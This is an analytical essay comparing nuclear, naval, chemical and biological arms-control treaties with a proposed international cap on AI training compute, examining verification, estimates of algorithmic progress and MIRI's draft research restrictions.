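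The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 banned nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The negotiators left out underground tests, which removed the need for on-site inspections, as the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* explains. Each side checked the other with its own instruments, and nobody has found a clear violation. Radioactive fallout, which had frightened the public, declined sharply, although France and China stayed outside the treaty and tested in the air, France until 1974 and China until 1980. Weapons development moved underground, where about three quarters of the world's roughly 2,000 nuclear tests have taken place, most of them after 1963.

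The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty worked well against fallout because it banned the open-air explosions that caused it. The treaty did little to stop new weapons, because designers could still test them underground. A ceiling on training runs would likewise work well only if developers had no other way to reach the capabilities that its supporters fear.

In July 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground tests as well. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty forbade explosions above 150 kilotons, about ten times the size of the Hiroshima bomb. According to *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993), the number came out of bargaining within the American government. The head of the US arms control agency recommended 75 kilotons, President Nixon proposed 100 in Moscow, and the Secretary of Defense then insisted on at least 150. Seismic stations abroad could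 easily have monitored any of these levels. Van der Vink and Paine think 150 was most likely chosen because it interfered least with American weapons work.

The treaty also took nearly two years to come into effect, and until then both sides were free to test above the limit. The United States used the time to test prototypes at two to seven times the limit, and assumed that the Soviet Union was doing much the same. In the 14 years after the limit took effect, the United States carried out about 220 underground explosions and the Soviet Union about 278. By then large tests mattered less, partly because designers had become better at predicting a big weapon's yield from smaller explosions. AI developers also use small training runs to predict the results of large ones, and a ceiling announced two years ahead would give them a strong reason to hurry their largest runs.

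The two governments then needed another treaty, signed in 1976, to stop either from passing off a large weapons test as an explosion for excavation.

### Fourteen years of arguing about a number

Everyone could detect a 150-kiloton explosion. The difficulty was measuring it, because inspectors had to infer the yield from the size of the seismic waves. The formula had the form

$$M = A + B \log q + \text{bias}$$

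where $M$ is the measured magnitude, $q$ the yield in kilotons, and $A$ and $B$ constants worked out from earlier tests. Because the yield appears as a logarithm, a small error in magnitude becomes a large one in kilotons. The bias term corrects for local geology. Hot rock under the Nevada test site weakens seismic waves, so a formula based on Nevada overestimates explosions elsewhere. When the United States set off an 80-kiloton bomb in Alaska in 1965, the Nevada formula put it at 300 kilotons.

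American officials knew about this, but they adopted a correction only about half as large as the seismic data suggested, to avoid underestimating Soviet tests. Soviet tests near the limit therefore looked like violations, and from 1981 to 1990 the US government repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" breaches. *Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests* (Evernden and Marsh, 1987) attributed the accusations to a failure to allow properly for geology. The Federation of American Scientists called the charge demonstrably false, citing a 1988 study by the congressional Office of Technology Assessment that found Soviet tests consistent with the limit.

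Sceptics read the same estimates differently. The Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* said that Soviet yields nearly doubled within a year of a change in American estimates, and apparently broke the 150-kiloton limit again. But with a better correction for geology, the yields of the largest Soviet explosions are almost identical and close to 150 kilotons, as they would be if the Soviet Union had tested up to the limit and stopped there.

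Some officials also misused the margin of error. American methods were accurate to within a factor of two, so 95% of measurements of a 150-kiloton test would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. These officials told Congress that the Soviet Union could therefore test at 300 kilotons without being caught. But van der Vink and Paine point out that a 300-kiloton test had less than one chance in 40 of appearing to be within the 150-kiloton limit, and was just as likely to appear to exceed 600.

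Combining independent measurements would have reduced the error. If each of $Z$ methods is accurate to within a factor of $K$, together they are accurate to within

$$F = K^{1/\sqrt{Z}}$$

so three methods with a factor of two each give a factor of about 1.5. The Reagan administration preferred an on-site method that measured the shock wave with a buried cable. At a joint experiment in Nevada in 1988, the cable put an American explosion at between 155 and 163 kilotons, an apparent violation, while Soviet seismographs put it at a legal 140. The Senate approved the treaty in 1990.

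Inspectors who estimate a training run's compute from chip-hours could face a similar argument. In the earlier example, the estimate for the same unexplained chip-hours varied by a factor of about 2.5, depending on how efficiently the operator ran the chips. Repeating the measurement won't shrink that gap, but logs, power data and chip counts might if their errors are independent. Otherwise a government could quote the higher figure for years to justify leaving the treaty, or the lower one to excuse an ally.

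### Battleships, cruisers and aircraft carriers

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers), the largest and most expensive weapons of their time. According to EBSCO, it capped their total tonnage at 525,000 tons each for the United States and Britain, 315,000 for Japan, and 175,000 each for France and Italy. Most existing fleets exceeded the caps, so the signatories scrapped many battleships. They also saved a great deal of money, which was a major aim of the treaty.

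The naval treaties between the world wars operated without inspections. The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's *Disarmament in Perspective* (1968) found no sign that the negotiators of any of these treaties had even considered a control body. Governments could rely on good faith partly because a battleship spends years in a shipyard and then sails in public. Foreign navies could count ships fairly well but couldn't weigh them, and some Italian and Japanese cruisers turned out to be well over the permitted size.

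Cruisers were the main gap in the treaty. It limited each one to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns but did not limit their number, and navies began building them to the maximum size. According to the history *Treaty Cruiser*, that maximum also became a minimum, because the US Navy had convinced itself that nothing smaller was worth building. A race in cruisers replaced the race in battleships. Talks in Geneva in 1927 failed, with the Americans wanting fewer, larger cruisers and the British wanting more, smaller ones. The three biggest navies did not agree on limits for cruiser tonnage until the 1930 London talks, eight years after the original treaty.

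The Washington Naval Treaty limited battleships, the dominant naval weapon of 1922, but helped to develop the aircraft carriers that replaced them. It limited carriers too, but navies had so few that most of their carrier allowance was unused, while their battleship allowance was nearly full. It also let each country build carriers from two capital ships that it would otherwise have scrapped. Somogyi and Blanton (2022), in *The Washington Naval Treaty*, conclude that these clauses did much to encourage carrier construction. Japan converted the *Akagi* and the *Kaga*, and both took part in the attack on Pearl Harbor.

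The Washington Naval Treaty limited battleships for about 14 years. Japan ended it openly and legally, giving notice in December 1934 that it would leave, and the limits ended two years later. Arms Control Wonk (2012) recounts that some later critics blamed the naval treaties for America's lack of preparation for the Second World War. The treaties were not the only cause, since Congress had kept the fleet even smaller than they allowed.

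The 1968 study also found little relation between how closely states supervised a treaty and how well its parties complied. Germany evaded the disarmament terms of the Treaty of Versailles despite the most intrusive inspections of the period, while the naval powers largely kept to their limits without inspectors. Compliance seemed to depend more on whether a country had negotiated the terms or had them imposed on it. But the victors of 1918 sent inspectors to Germany because they expected it to cheat, so the comparison doesn't show that inspection is useless.

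### Biological and chemical weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and banned a class of weapons but provided no inspectors. A state that suspected a violation could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Within about two years of signing, the Soviet leadership had set up Biopreparat, which looked from outside like a civilian pharmaceutical organisation. It eventually employed tens of thousands of people and developed weapons from anthrax, plague and smallpox.

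Outsiders got a hint in 1979, when anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and the United States suspected a laboratory leak but couldn't prove it. Much better evidence came in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the head of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain.

Biopreparat was enormous but still hard to identify, because its buildings and fermenters resembled those of a vaccine industry. An AI treaty could have the same problem if inspectors can find a datacentre but can't establish what its chips are doing. Later attempts to add inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention failed, which Daley attributes partly to disputes over commercial secrets, biodefence and export controls.

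The countries that complied with the Biological Weapons Convention had mostly given up such weapons already. Britain abandoned its offensive programme in the 1950s, and the United States renounced its own in 1969. The convention may have discouraged other countries from starting programmes, but it did not stop the Soviet Union's, which was the largest in history.

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, is much more thorough. An older ban on poison gas covered only gas released from projectiles, as Lamberth and Scharre recall in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, and Germany got round it at Ypres in 1915 by releasing chlorine from canisters. The convention prohibits any toxic chemical, in any amount, that someone intends to use as a weapon. Only the routine checks have thresholds. A plant that makes more than 30 tonnes a year of phosgene, a First World War gas also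 used to make plastics, has to be declared, and inspectors may visit if it makes more than 200. The rules for nerve agents are far stricter, and a country may hold no more than a tonne in total of the most dangerous chemicals for permitted purposes such as research.

An AI treaty could copy this arrangement by banning superintelligence at any level of compute but inspecting only projects above a threshold. The ban would then cover smaller projects too, and a whistleblower could report a dangerous one as a violation, but the ban would not make inspectors more likely to find it.

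By 2023, members of the Chemical Weapons Convention had destroyed all the stockpiles they had declared, more than 72,000 tonnes. The convention was less successful with undeclared weapons. Syria joined in 2013 and handed over about 1,300 tonnes, but international investigators later concluded that its air force had used sarin and chlorine in 2017. Russia finished destroying its declared stockpile in 2017. In March 2018, somebody poisoned a former Russian spy in England with a Novichok nerve agent, and Britain blamed the Russian state. The convention's lists did not name Novichok agents at the time, although its general ban covered them.

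Challenge inspections were meant for such cases, but no member requested one in the convention's first 28 years. An accuser risks revealing its sources, and if inspectors find nothing, the suspect can claim to have been cleared. The power to demand an inspection may still deter some cheating. The AI proposals depend on it for far more, since a short-notice visit would be their main way to examine a suspected covert datacentre.

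### The Non-Proliferation Treaty and North Korea

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, nearly every country without nuclear weapons agreed not to build them and to let inspectors account for its nuclear material. Monitoring material makes sense because, according to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, getting weapons-grade uranium or plutonium is the hardest step in making a bomb, while design and assembly are relatively simple. Both metals are also rare and radioactive. The case for monitoring AI chips is similar. But making a bomb from plutonium is as hard today as it was in 1968, while a given number of chips can do more each year.

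North Korea joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985 and in 1992 let inspectors check its declaration that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium. Samples suggested that it had separated more, and on more occasions, than it admitted. It then refused access to two suspected waste sites and announced that it would leave the treaty. A 1994 deal with the United States froze its plutonium production but collapsed in 2002, after the United States accused it of secretly enriching uranium. North Korea left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

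Inspectors caught North Korea's false nuclear declaration within months, although the case is often cited as proof that such treaties can't be verified. Other governments did not find a way to stop the programme in the 14 years that followed. A large hidden cluster could finish a forbidden AI training run in about three months, so the parties to an AI treaty would need to agree on a response before the first violation.

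Iraq is a better example of failed verification. It nearly built a bomb while inspectors were visiting its declared sites, and the full extent of the programme emerged only after the Gulf War of 1991. Governments responded by giving inspectors wider powers. These stronger systems, in this and other nuclear treaties, have had no known major failures and have caught the few known serious attempts at cheating. That record is encouraging, though it would not include any cheating that went undetected. It was also possible only because the world survived the failures of the weaker systems long enough to fix them.

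### How close is the likeness to AI?

| What the treaty limited | Is the activity physically distinctive? | Is the unlimited or unchecked part harmless? | Does one hidden violation matter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear tests outside the ground | Yes | No, new weapons came from underground tests | Very little |
| Nuclear tests above 150 kilotons | Yes, but the yield is hard to measure | No | Very little |
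| Battleships | Yes | No, cruisers and carriers took over | Not much, since one ship rarely decides a war |
| Biological weapons | No | No, a small laboratory can be dangerous | Possibly a great deal |
| Chemical weapons | Partly | Mostly, though small amounts can kill many people | Terrible locally, but rarely decisive |
| Nuclear weapons in new states | Yes, at the stage of making the material | Mostly, while inspectors watch civilian plants | A lot, but other states can still deter the new one |
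| AI training runs above $10^{26}$ FLOP | The site usually is, the use of its chips much less so | Only while dangerous systems need more compute than that | Perhaps everything, if supporters are right about superintelligence |

Large training runs are fairly close to the nuclear cases in physical distinctiveness, and much closer to them than to germs. Distributed training weakens the comparison, because a cheater could split a run among several buildings, which isn't possible with a battleship.

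The precedents are less favourable about the activity a treaty still permits. Under the test bans and the naval treaties, states put money and talent into whatever remained legal. AI labs wouldn't have to start from nothing either, since they already improve models by letting them reason for longer after training. The precedents can't show whether, or how soon, better methods would make the permitted work dangerous, because that is a technical question.

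The greatest difference is in the last column. A secret nuclear test or an extra cruiser gave a state only a small advantage, so negotiators could tolerate imperfect checks. Daley notes that discovering a forbidden run only after someone has trained and copied the model provides "information, not a warning". If a single run could produce an uncontrollable superintelligence, none of the arms treaties is a close precedent for how reliable verification would need to be. If AI brings large but ordinary military advantages, the treaties are much closer precedents, and an AI treaty that misses an occasional violation could still be worth having.

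### Did the treaties restrain anyone who wanted to cheat?

Supporters of partial treaties can point out that nine states have nuclear weapons today, whereas Kennedy worried in 1963 that there might be 15 to 25 in the 1970s. Inspections made secret programmes slower and more expensive, and a state that did not want the bomb could go without it, knowing that its neighbours were also being inspected.

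Sceptics reply that most of the treaty's members never much wanted a bomb. India, Pakistan and Israel did want one and stayed out, and North Korea left. Lamberth and Scharre similarly find that, across many weapons, arms control succeeds most often when the weapon is not especially valuable. Governments have largely given up chemical weapons but kept nuclear ones, which are far more horrible. By this reasoning, a treaty on superintelligence would be especially unlikely to succeed, because any government that believed it could control the technology would consider it important.

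A country with no interest in the bomb would have complied with the Non-Proliferation Treaty anyway, so counting compliant members can't show whether the treaty restrains states that want to cheat. States that joined and still pursued nuclear weapons are more useful evidence. Iraq, Libya, South Korea and Taiwan all did so at some point, and none of them built a bomb. As far as anyone knows, North Korea is the only such state that did. So the sceptics seem to be wrong that these treaties never coincide with restraint by a state that wants to cheat.

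But the treaty rarely ended a nuclear weapons programme by itself. In the 1970s the United States pressed South Korea, which depended on American troops for its defence, to give up its programme. In 1988 an informant exposed Taiwan's programme, and the United States pressured Taiwan into closing it. Libya gave up its programme in 2003 after secret talks with the United States and Britain, and Iraq lost its programme after losing a war. Inspections and treaty obligations gave stronger countries evidence and a reason to act, and those countries applied the pressure or military force. An AI treaty would above all have to restrain the United States and China, and neither has a stronger ally that could make it close a secret project.

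## What if better algorithms make a small project enough?

The compute needed for a given capability keeps falling, which gives a ceiling on training runs a weakness that the nuclear treaties did not have. A ceiling that stops every dangerous run today might permit one in a few years, even if nobody cheats. The number of years depends mostly on the speed of algorithmic progress, and published estimates of that speed differ by a factor of twenty.

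### Measuring algorithmic progress

Researchers measure improvements in AI methods by how much compute they save. If developers needed $9 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP to reach a certain test score last year and need $3 \times 10^{24}$ this year, their methods have improved threefold. This yearly gain, written $g$, comes from better training data as well as better code, and Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that data may account for most of it.

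The standard estimate comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, who used more than 200 evaluations of models from 2012 to 2023. They fitted a statistical model to separate the effect of larger training runs from the effect of better methods. The compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. Halving every eight months gives

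$$g = 2^{12/8} \approx 2.8$$

which people usually round to 3. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed about 4 in 2025, according to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*.

The 2024 estimate covers only pre-training, the main phase in which a model learns to predict text. It also assumes that all labs have equally good methods at any given time, which is false. A researcher who worked on the 2024 study calls this objection potentially devastating in Epoch AI's review, and reports that updated data widen the interval to between 1.5 and 64 times a year.

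Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models on a single scale by combining their scores on 38 tests. They then assumed that

$$\text{capability} = k \ln F + b$$

where $F$ is training compute, $k$ is how much capability rises with compute, and $b$ is the quality of the methods. If $b$ rises by $\Delta b$ in a year, developers need less compute by a factor of

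$$g = e^{\Delta b / k}$$

With $\Delta b \approx 0.297$ and $k \approx 0.168$, this comes to about 6. But the value of $k$ came from only twelve models, in three generations of Meta's Llama, and a small change in $k$ changes the result a lot because $k$ is in an exponent. The second generation alone implies a gain of 4, and Llama 3.1 implies 20. The full range is from 1, which would mean no progress, to 50.

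MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Aaron Scher, uses a simpler method. Scher picked a score on an index of ten tests, found each model that reached it with less compute than any before, and fitted a line through those models to see how fast the compute requirement fell. He repeated this for a range of scores, using models from 2023 to 2025. The median gain was 16 times a year, and an average weighted by Scher's judgement was 57, which he rounds to 60. Gains at individual score levels ranged from 2 to about 30,000, so the exact average deserves little weight. Scher expected a gain of 20 times over the following year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

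A critic replied that the result was high because it included Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, whose developers had used a lot of compute to make up for inefficient methods. Scher removed both models and still got 16 and 44. The critic withdrew that objection but still considered the method unreliable. The critic then forecast a score for one DeepSeek model that implied a gain of about 13, so even the critic expected progress much faster than 3 on this measure.

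MIRI's figure is higher partly because it measures catch-up, which is how quickly developers can repeat what somebody has already done with less compute. One way to do this is distillation, which trains a small model on a larger one's outputs. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the larger model's ability for about 3% of its training compute. The catch-up rate is probably too high for a treaty that takes effect before anyone has built a dangerous system, because developers would have no such system to copy, but it is closer to the right rate for one that takes effect afterwards.

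### How long would a fixed ceiling last?

Let $C$ be the compute that a capability needs today and $T$ the treaty's threshold. After $t$ years of progress the capability needs $C/g^t$, and it falls to the threshold when

$$t = \frac{\ln(C/T)}{\ln g}$$

If $C = 5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP, roughly what Epoch estimates xAI used for Grok 4, and the threshold $T$ is $10^{25}$ FLOP, then $C/T$ is 50. At a gain of 3 per year, the ceiling lasts $\ln 50 / \ln 3 \approx 3.6$ years. The table gives the years for other gains and two other thresholds.

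| Yearly gain | Whose estimate | Ceiling of $10^{26}$ | Ceiling of $10^{25}$ | Ceiling of $10^{24}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 1.5 | 3.6 | 5.7 |
| 6 | Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 0.9 | 2.2 | 3.5 |
| 10 | Epoch AI's best guess, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50 | 0.7 | 1.7 | 2.7 |
| 16 | MIRI, median | 0.6 | 1.4 | 2.2 |
| 60 | MIRI, weighted average | 0.4 | 1.0 | 1.5 |

Lowering the ceiling tenfold adds about two years of protection if algorithmic efficiency triples each year, and about seven months if it grows 60-fold each year. The ceilings in the table would affect universities very differently, but even at the slowest rate of improvement, the protection they provide differs by only about four years.

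Even the bottom row may be optimistic for capabilities that somebody has already reached. About six months after Grok 4 came out, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 matched its score on Epoch's index with an estimated $5.8 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, which is 86 times less compute. On that evidence, a ceiling of $10^{25}$ would have kept Grok 4's level of capability out of reach for half a year. The compute estimates are uncertain, and Grok 4 was an inefficient baseline, since GPT-5 did as well a month later with several times less compute. But negotiators would have the same problem, because they would set the ceiling by looking at the largest known runs, and another lab might already have better methods.

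Nobody knows $C$ for superintelligence. If building it with today's methods would take a hundred times as much compute as Grok 4, the ceiling lasts 4.2 years at a gain of 3, or 1.1 years at a gain of 60. If it would take much less compute than Grok 4, the ceiling may already be too high.

The formula's results are worst for treaties meant to last for decades, as MIRI's might have to. If $g$ stayed at 3, twenty years of progress would cut the requirement from $5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP to about $1.4 \times 10^{17}$, which one H100 could perform in six minutes. That is hard to believe, and progress would presumably slow down long before then. But a ceiling of $10^{25}$ FLOP would last twenty years only if $g$ averaged no more than about 1.2, and a ceiling of $10^{24}$ only if it averaged no more than about 1.4. Both figures are well below every central estimate in the table, so a treaty could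 last that long only if algorithmic progress slowed down a great deal.

### Would progress slow if large runs stopped?

There is some reason to think it would. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to identify which inventions had produced the gains. They took a small Transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models, changed one component at a time, and measured how much extra compute it needed. Most improvements cut the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Combined with the switch from the LSTM, an older design that reads text one word at a time, the improvements cut it by a factor of 7.9. Adding published estimates for the changes they didn't test brought the total to about 76, compared with the 2024 study's estimate of 22,000 for the same period.

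Gundlach and colleagues think the scale of training explains most of this gap. When they trained LSTMs and Transformers of several sizes, the Transformer's advantage grew from 7.9-fold at an easy performance level to 29-fold at a harder one. They extrapolated a 352-fold advantage over an LSTM for a typical large run in 2023. A better balance between model size and the amount of training data added a factor of 3.7. On a logarithmic scale, these two changes made up 88% of the gains they could reconstruct. For very small runs, methods may have improved only about 20-fold over the whole period, which is slower than hardware improved.

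If that is right, much of what looked like a stream of new ideas was really a few ideas that paid off more as the runs got bigger. A ceiling would stop the runs getting bigger. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) gives an extreme version of this in an appendix:

$$\text{capability} = \min(A, F) \times F$$

where $A$ is the quality of the methods and $F$ is training compute, in suitable units. Once $A$ is larger than $F$, better methods add nothing until compute grows. A treaty that held $F$ fixed would then hold capability fixed too, however clever the researchers were.

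But *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* also offers a less reassuring explanation, which is that researchers may have found methods that suit large training runs because their runs were getting larger. Under a ceiling on run size, they would look for methods that suit small runs, and nobody knows how many of those exist.

The experiments were also very small. Epoch AI points out that Gundlach and colleagues trained models with at most $10^{18}$ FLOP and extrapolated to $10^{23}$. They didn't test better data, the reinforcement learning behind recent reasoning models, or anything invented after 2023. Models have since improved during a year when training compute hardly grew. Better data explains this more easily than scale does.

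*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimates how much compute it took to discover 36 innovations used in two open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, by adding up the compute behind the experiments in each original paper. About half would have been possible with no more compute than it took to train GPT-2, a 2019 model, or with only eight H100s. A quarter needed almost no FLOP, often because they were faster ways of doing the same arithmetic. The experiments in the paper that introduced the Transformer took about $4 \times 10^{19}$ FLOP in total, which one H100 could do in 28 hours.

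Barnett concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. The result is awkward for MIRI, where he works, which makes it more credible. His totals leave out failed experiments and most of the later work showing that an idea still helped in large models, so the innovations took more compute than he counted. Among innovations that needed a significant amount of compute, the amount grew by a factor of about 2.5 a year, and on that trend the typical one would need $10^{24}$ FLOP by 2028. A low cap might then hinder research as well as training, though researchers with less compute would probably waste less of it.

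The two studies conflict less than they appear to. Inventing the Transformer took little compute, but it was only a moderate improvement in small experiments. Its full value appeared at sizes that MIRI's treaty would monitor or forbid. Researchers restricted to small runs could still have the next idea of this kind, but they would struggle to distinguish it from ideas that stop working at scale. Epoch AI cites Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations look good in small runs and disappoint in large ones. A commenter on *Algorithmic Improvement Is Probably Faster Than Scaling Now* argues that most past innovations would never have happened without cheaper compute, because they depended on trial and error that the published papers leave out.

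A ceiling would therefore probably lower $g$, but nobody has measured by how much. If it halved $g$ from 3 to 1.5, a ceiling of $10^{25}$ would last nearly ten years instead of less than four. That would make the treaty very worthwhile for a government that wants ten years, though the ceiling would still fall well short of lasting several decades.

*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) argues that progress for smaller developers could slow substantially if leading firms keep their innovations to themselves, but that small developers would still catch up in the long run as long as the field as a whole makes some progress. A treaty that closed the leading projects could spread their methods faster, because their staff would have to look for jobs elsewhere.

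### Capability gained after training

A model can also perform better by computing for longer when someone uses it, as o1 and later reasoning models do. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that this improved the first reasoning models as much as a tenfold increase in pre-training compute would have. In the formula, a tenfold fall in $C$ shortens the time a ceiling lasts by 2.1 years at a gain of 3 a year. The improvement from reasoning also arrived in one step, within a few months.

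*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* compares Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B with Qwen3-30B-A3B, a reasoning model the Chinese company released seven and a half months later. The newer model did better with about a tenth of the training compute, but it was more expensive to use because it wrote much longer answers. MIRI's estimate counts the whole gain as progress, since it scores reasoning models at their highest effort and ignores the cost of running them. Scher defends this choice by arguing that the cost is small for the tasks that matter, citing a study in which AI developed working cyberattacks for about \$24 each. His critic thought the cost would matter for harder tasks.

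A covert project that makes up for a small training run with long reasoning still needs chips, which helps a treaty. A rule that counts chips applies however they are used, while a FLOP limit on training doesn't cover the reasoning. But this protection depends on an accurate chip count, and a project that wants a few important answers needs far fewer chips than a company with millions of users.

The most alarming use of that computing time would be AI research. Suppose that each doubling of cumulative research effort multiplies the efficiency of AI methods by $2^r$. If AI systems do the research and $r$ is above 1, each improvement leads to a larger one, and progress keeps accelerating. Published estimates of $r$ fall on both sides of 1. Epoch AI's review concludes that a shortage of compute will probably prevent this acceleration, but still gives a chance of about 15% to a 100,000-fold efficiency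 gain within a year of automating the research. At that rate, a ceiling of $10^{25}$ would last four months, and MIRI's ceiling of $10^{24}$ would last six and a half.

Inspectors would struggle to police this. Scher and colleagues say it is much easier to verify that nobody is training a new model than that existing models are not doing dangerous work such as AI research. In August 2025 they thought existing models were not obviously capable enough for such work to matter. Their draft depends on that judgement, which needs revisiting because models have since become much more capable. If existing models can already speed up research substantially, leaving them running in monitored datacentres is no longer a safe concession.

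### Lowering the ceiling every year

The simplest response is to lower the limits as methods improve. At a gain of 3, the ceiling would have to fall by two-thirds every year, and so would the size of the smallest cluster that inspectors monitor. In MIRI's draft, that size starts at 16 H100-equivalents. It would shrink to a single H100 in two and a half years, or in eight months at a gain of 60. After that, the treaty would have to cover gaming computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor those and say it would be morally undesirable to try.

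If algorithms became three times more efficient each year, a treaty with a ceiling of $10^{26}$ FLOP and a cut-off of 1,600 chips could keep lowering its limits for nearly seven years before the cut-off reached a single chip. It has this extra time because it allows much larger runs in the meantime. That is reasonable if a run of $10^{26}$ FLOP is safe today, but if it isn't, the treaty fails in its first year.

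Progress also comes in jumps, which makes a timetable of reductions unreliable. According to the 2024 estimate, the Transformer alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years' progress at the average rate. Reviewers could respond to a published jump, but if a state kept one secret, they would continue lowering the ceiling at the old rate while that state trained legally, or nearly legally, below it.

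### What would a research ban cover?

MIRI's draft therefore restricts research too. Scher and colleagues call this controversial and "normally a bad idea", but they see no alternative if the treaty is to last. Article VIII of the draft restricts research of four kinds:

- training methods that would significantly raise the capability of general-purpose AI, or dramatically cut the compute it needs
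- ways to spread training over many sites, outside monitored datacentres, or to stay under the thresholds
- advances in the manufacture of AI chips
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

Chip research is on the list because a more efficient chip makes a secret datacentre smaller and easier to hide, and a new manufacturing process could create an unmonitored supply of chips. The article could also extend to other approaches, such as AI modelled on the brain, if they seemed likely to lead to superintelligence.

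A division of the treaty's technical body would classify each restricted topic as controlled or banned. Researchers could continue controlled work if they made it available for review. Banned work would have to stop, and nobody could fund, teach, publish or host it. Research on particular uses, such as medical diagnosis, drug discovery or robots for specific tasks, would stay legal if it did not advance general capabilities. The division could change any of these categories later.

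Article IX deals with compliance. Each government would have an agency that keeps in touch with researchers in neighbouring fields, punishes violations, and gives people who stumble on a banned discovery a secure way to report it. American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, track where former AI specialists now work, and place auditors in high-risk organisations such as former AI labs. Inspectors at approved training runs would look for unfamiliar methods, which would be evidence of forbidden research.

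Some of this has precedent. Under a 1946 American law, information about nuclear weapon design is secret from the moment it exists, even if a private citizen thought of it. In 1975, biologists meeting at Asilomar in California agreed to avoid certain experiments with recombinant DNA. From 1994, an international centre paid former Soviet weapons scientists to do peaceful work. Scher and colleagues suggest similar incentives for AI researchers who lose their jobs.

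The United States controlled cryptography as a munition until 1996. This is probably the closest precedent for restricting AI research, because both are mathematics that anyone can do on a computer. It is not an encouraging precedent, since strong encryption software spread around the world while the controls were in force.

### How many people would it affect?

Scher and colleagues think that a few hundred people are critical to frontier development. They estimate that the top AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff, based on adding up the contributors named for six recent models and allowing for labs that don't publish such lists. About 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences. The leading hardware companies employ around a million people, though only a few thousand may be crucial. Tens of millions of people know the basics of AI.

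Interviewing the 5,000 once a year would take about 20 interviews each working day, which two large governments could easily manage. Interviewing the 70,000 would take about 280 a day, which is still possible but would require a large bureaucracy. People with something to hide can also lie.

The smaller figures are also counts of the wrong people for a research ban. They cover the few hundred specialists who may be essential for spending a billion dollars of compute well, but the ban is meant to stop somebody from making a cheap discovery that removes the need for the billion dollars. Half the innovations in Barnett's list needed no more than a well-equipped university group has. The experiments behind the Transformer used 250 times less compute than the threshold at which MIRI's draft starts to monitor a training run, so the draft's rules on chips and FLOP would not have caught them. Scher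 and colleagues think intelligence agencies would probably notice a large secret effort, but accept that a few researchers with ordinary hardware might escape detection.

A ban could still slow progress without catching everyone. Most researchers want a legal job, a salary and a publication record, and Scher and colleagues propose starting by cutting off funding and publication. Progress in AI has depended on thousands of people reading and improving on each other's work. A handful of people working in secret, without outside colleagues or large computers, would almost certainly be slower. A government programme would be harder to slow, since it can pay its own staff, protect them from prosecution and read whatever research remains public.

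### Vague categories, free inquiry and secrecy

Article VIII leaves officials to decide how large a gain is "significant" and how large a saving is "dramatic". The exception for particular uses is also unclear, because researchers often don't know how general their work is. The inventors of the Transformer were mainly working on machine translation, a specific and harmless use, and an official reading their plans in 2016 would have had little reason to object. Officials would have to forbid a great deal of ordinary work to stop the next such discovery.

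Letting the division change the definitions solves part of this, since it could ban a line of work once its importance became clear. But by then people would have read about the work. Researchers would also be unsure whether next year's rules would end their careers, and many would avoid the whole area, including parts the treaty was not meant to restrict.

Safety research may be one of those parts. The halt is meant to give researchers time to learn how to control advanced AI, but some of that work overlaps with making AI more capable. Training on human feedback, for instance, made language models better behaved and much more useful. If officials decided that the ban covered the next technique of this kind, the treaty would slow the safety research it was meant to make time for.

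In the United States, a ban on publishing would face a constitutional challenge. The courts have never settled whether the government can make a private person's idea about nuclear weapons secret. They nearly had to in 1979, when the government sued to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an account of the hydrogen bomb, but the government dropped the case. A ban on teaching and publishing machine-learning methods would affect far more people than nuclear secrecy does. Scher and colleagues concede that a system for tracking researchers could help an authoritarian government, but they argue that superintelligence controlled by one company or state would concentrate power far more. That argument is persuasive only to someone who already thinks superintelligence is likely without the treaty.

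Secrecy also creates dangers. The reporting channels and reviews would gather the world's most dangerous AI methods in one organisation, with a representative from every member state, and the draft requires it to pass what it learns to Washington and Beijing. A government planning to break the treaty could use the organisation as a source of ideas. Secrecy would also hide the rate of progress. Researchers can estimate $g$ today because labs publish models and scores. If new methods became secret, the people who set the ceiling would have much less evidence to use.

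### Does the treaty still avoid having to track research?

Restricting only the largest labs would still work for a few years. If the treaty capped training runs at $10^{24}$ FLOP and algorithms became 3 times more efficient each year, it would take more than five years before a run under the cap could match today's largest. Governments could leave researchers alone during that time. If efficiency grew 10 times each year, they would have less than three years. These periods could be longer if ending large runs slows algorithmic progress, or if superintelligence needs much more compute than any model so far. They could be much shorter if AI systems take over the research.

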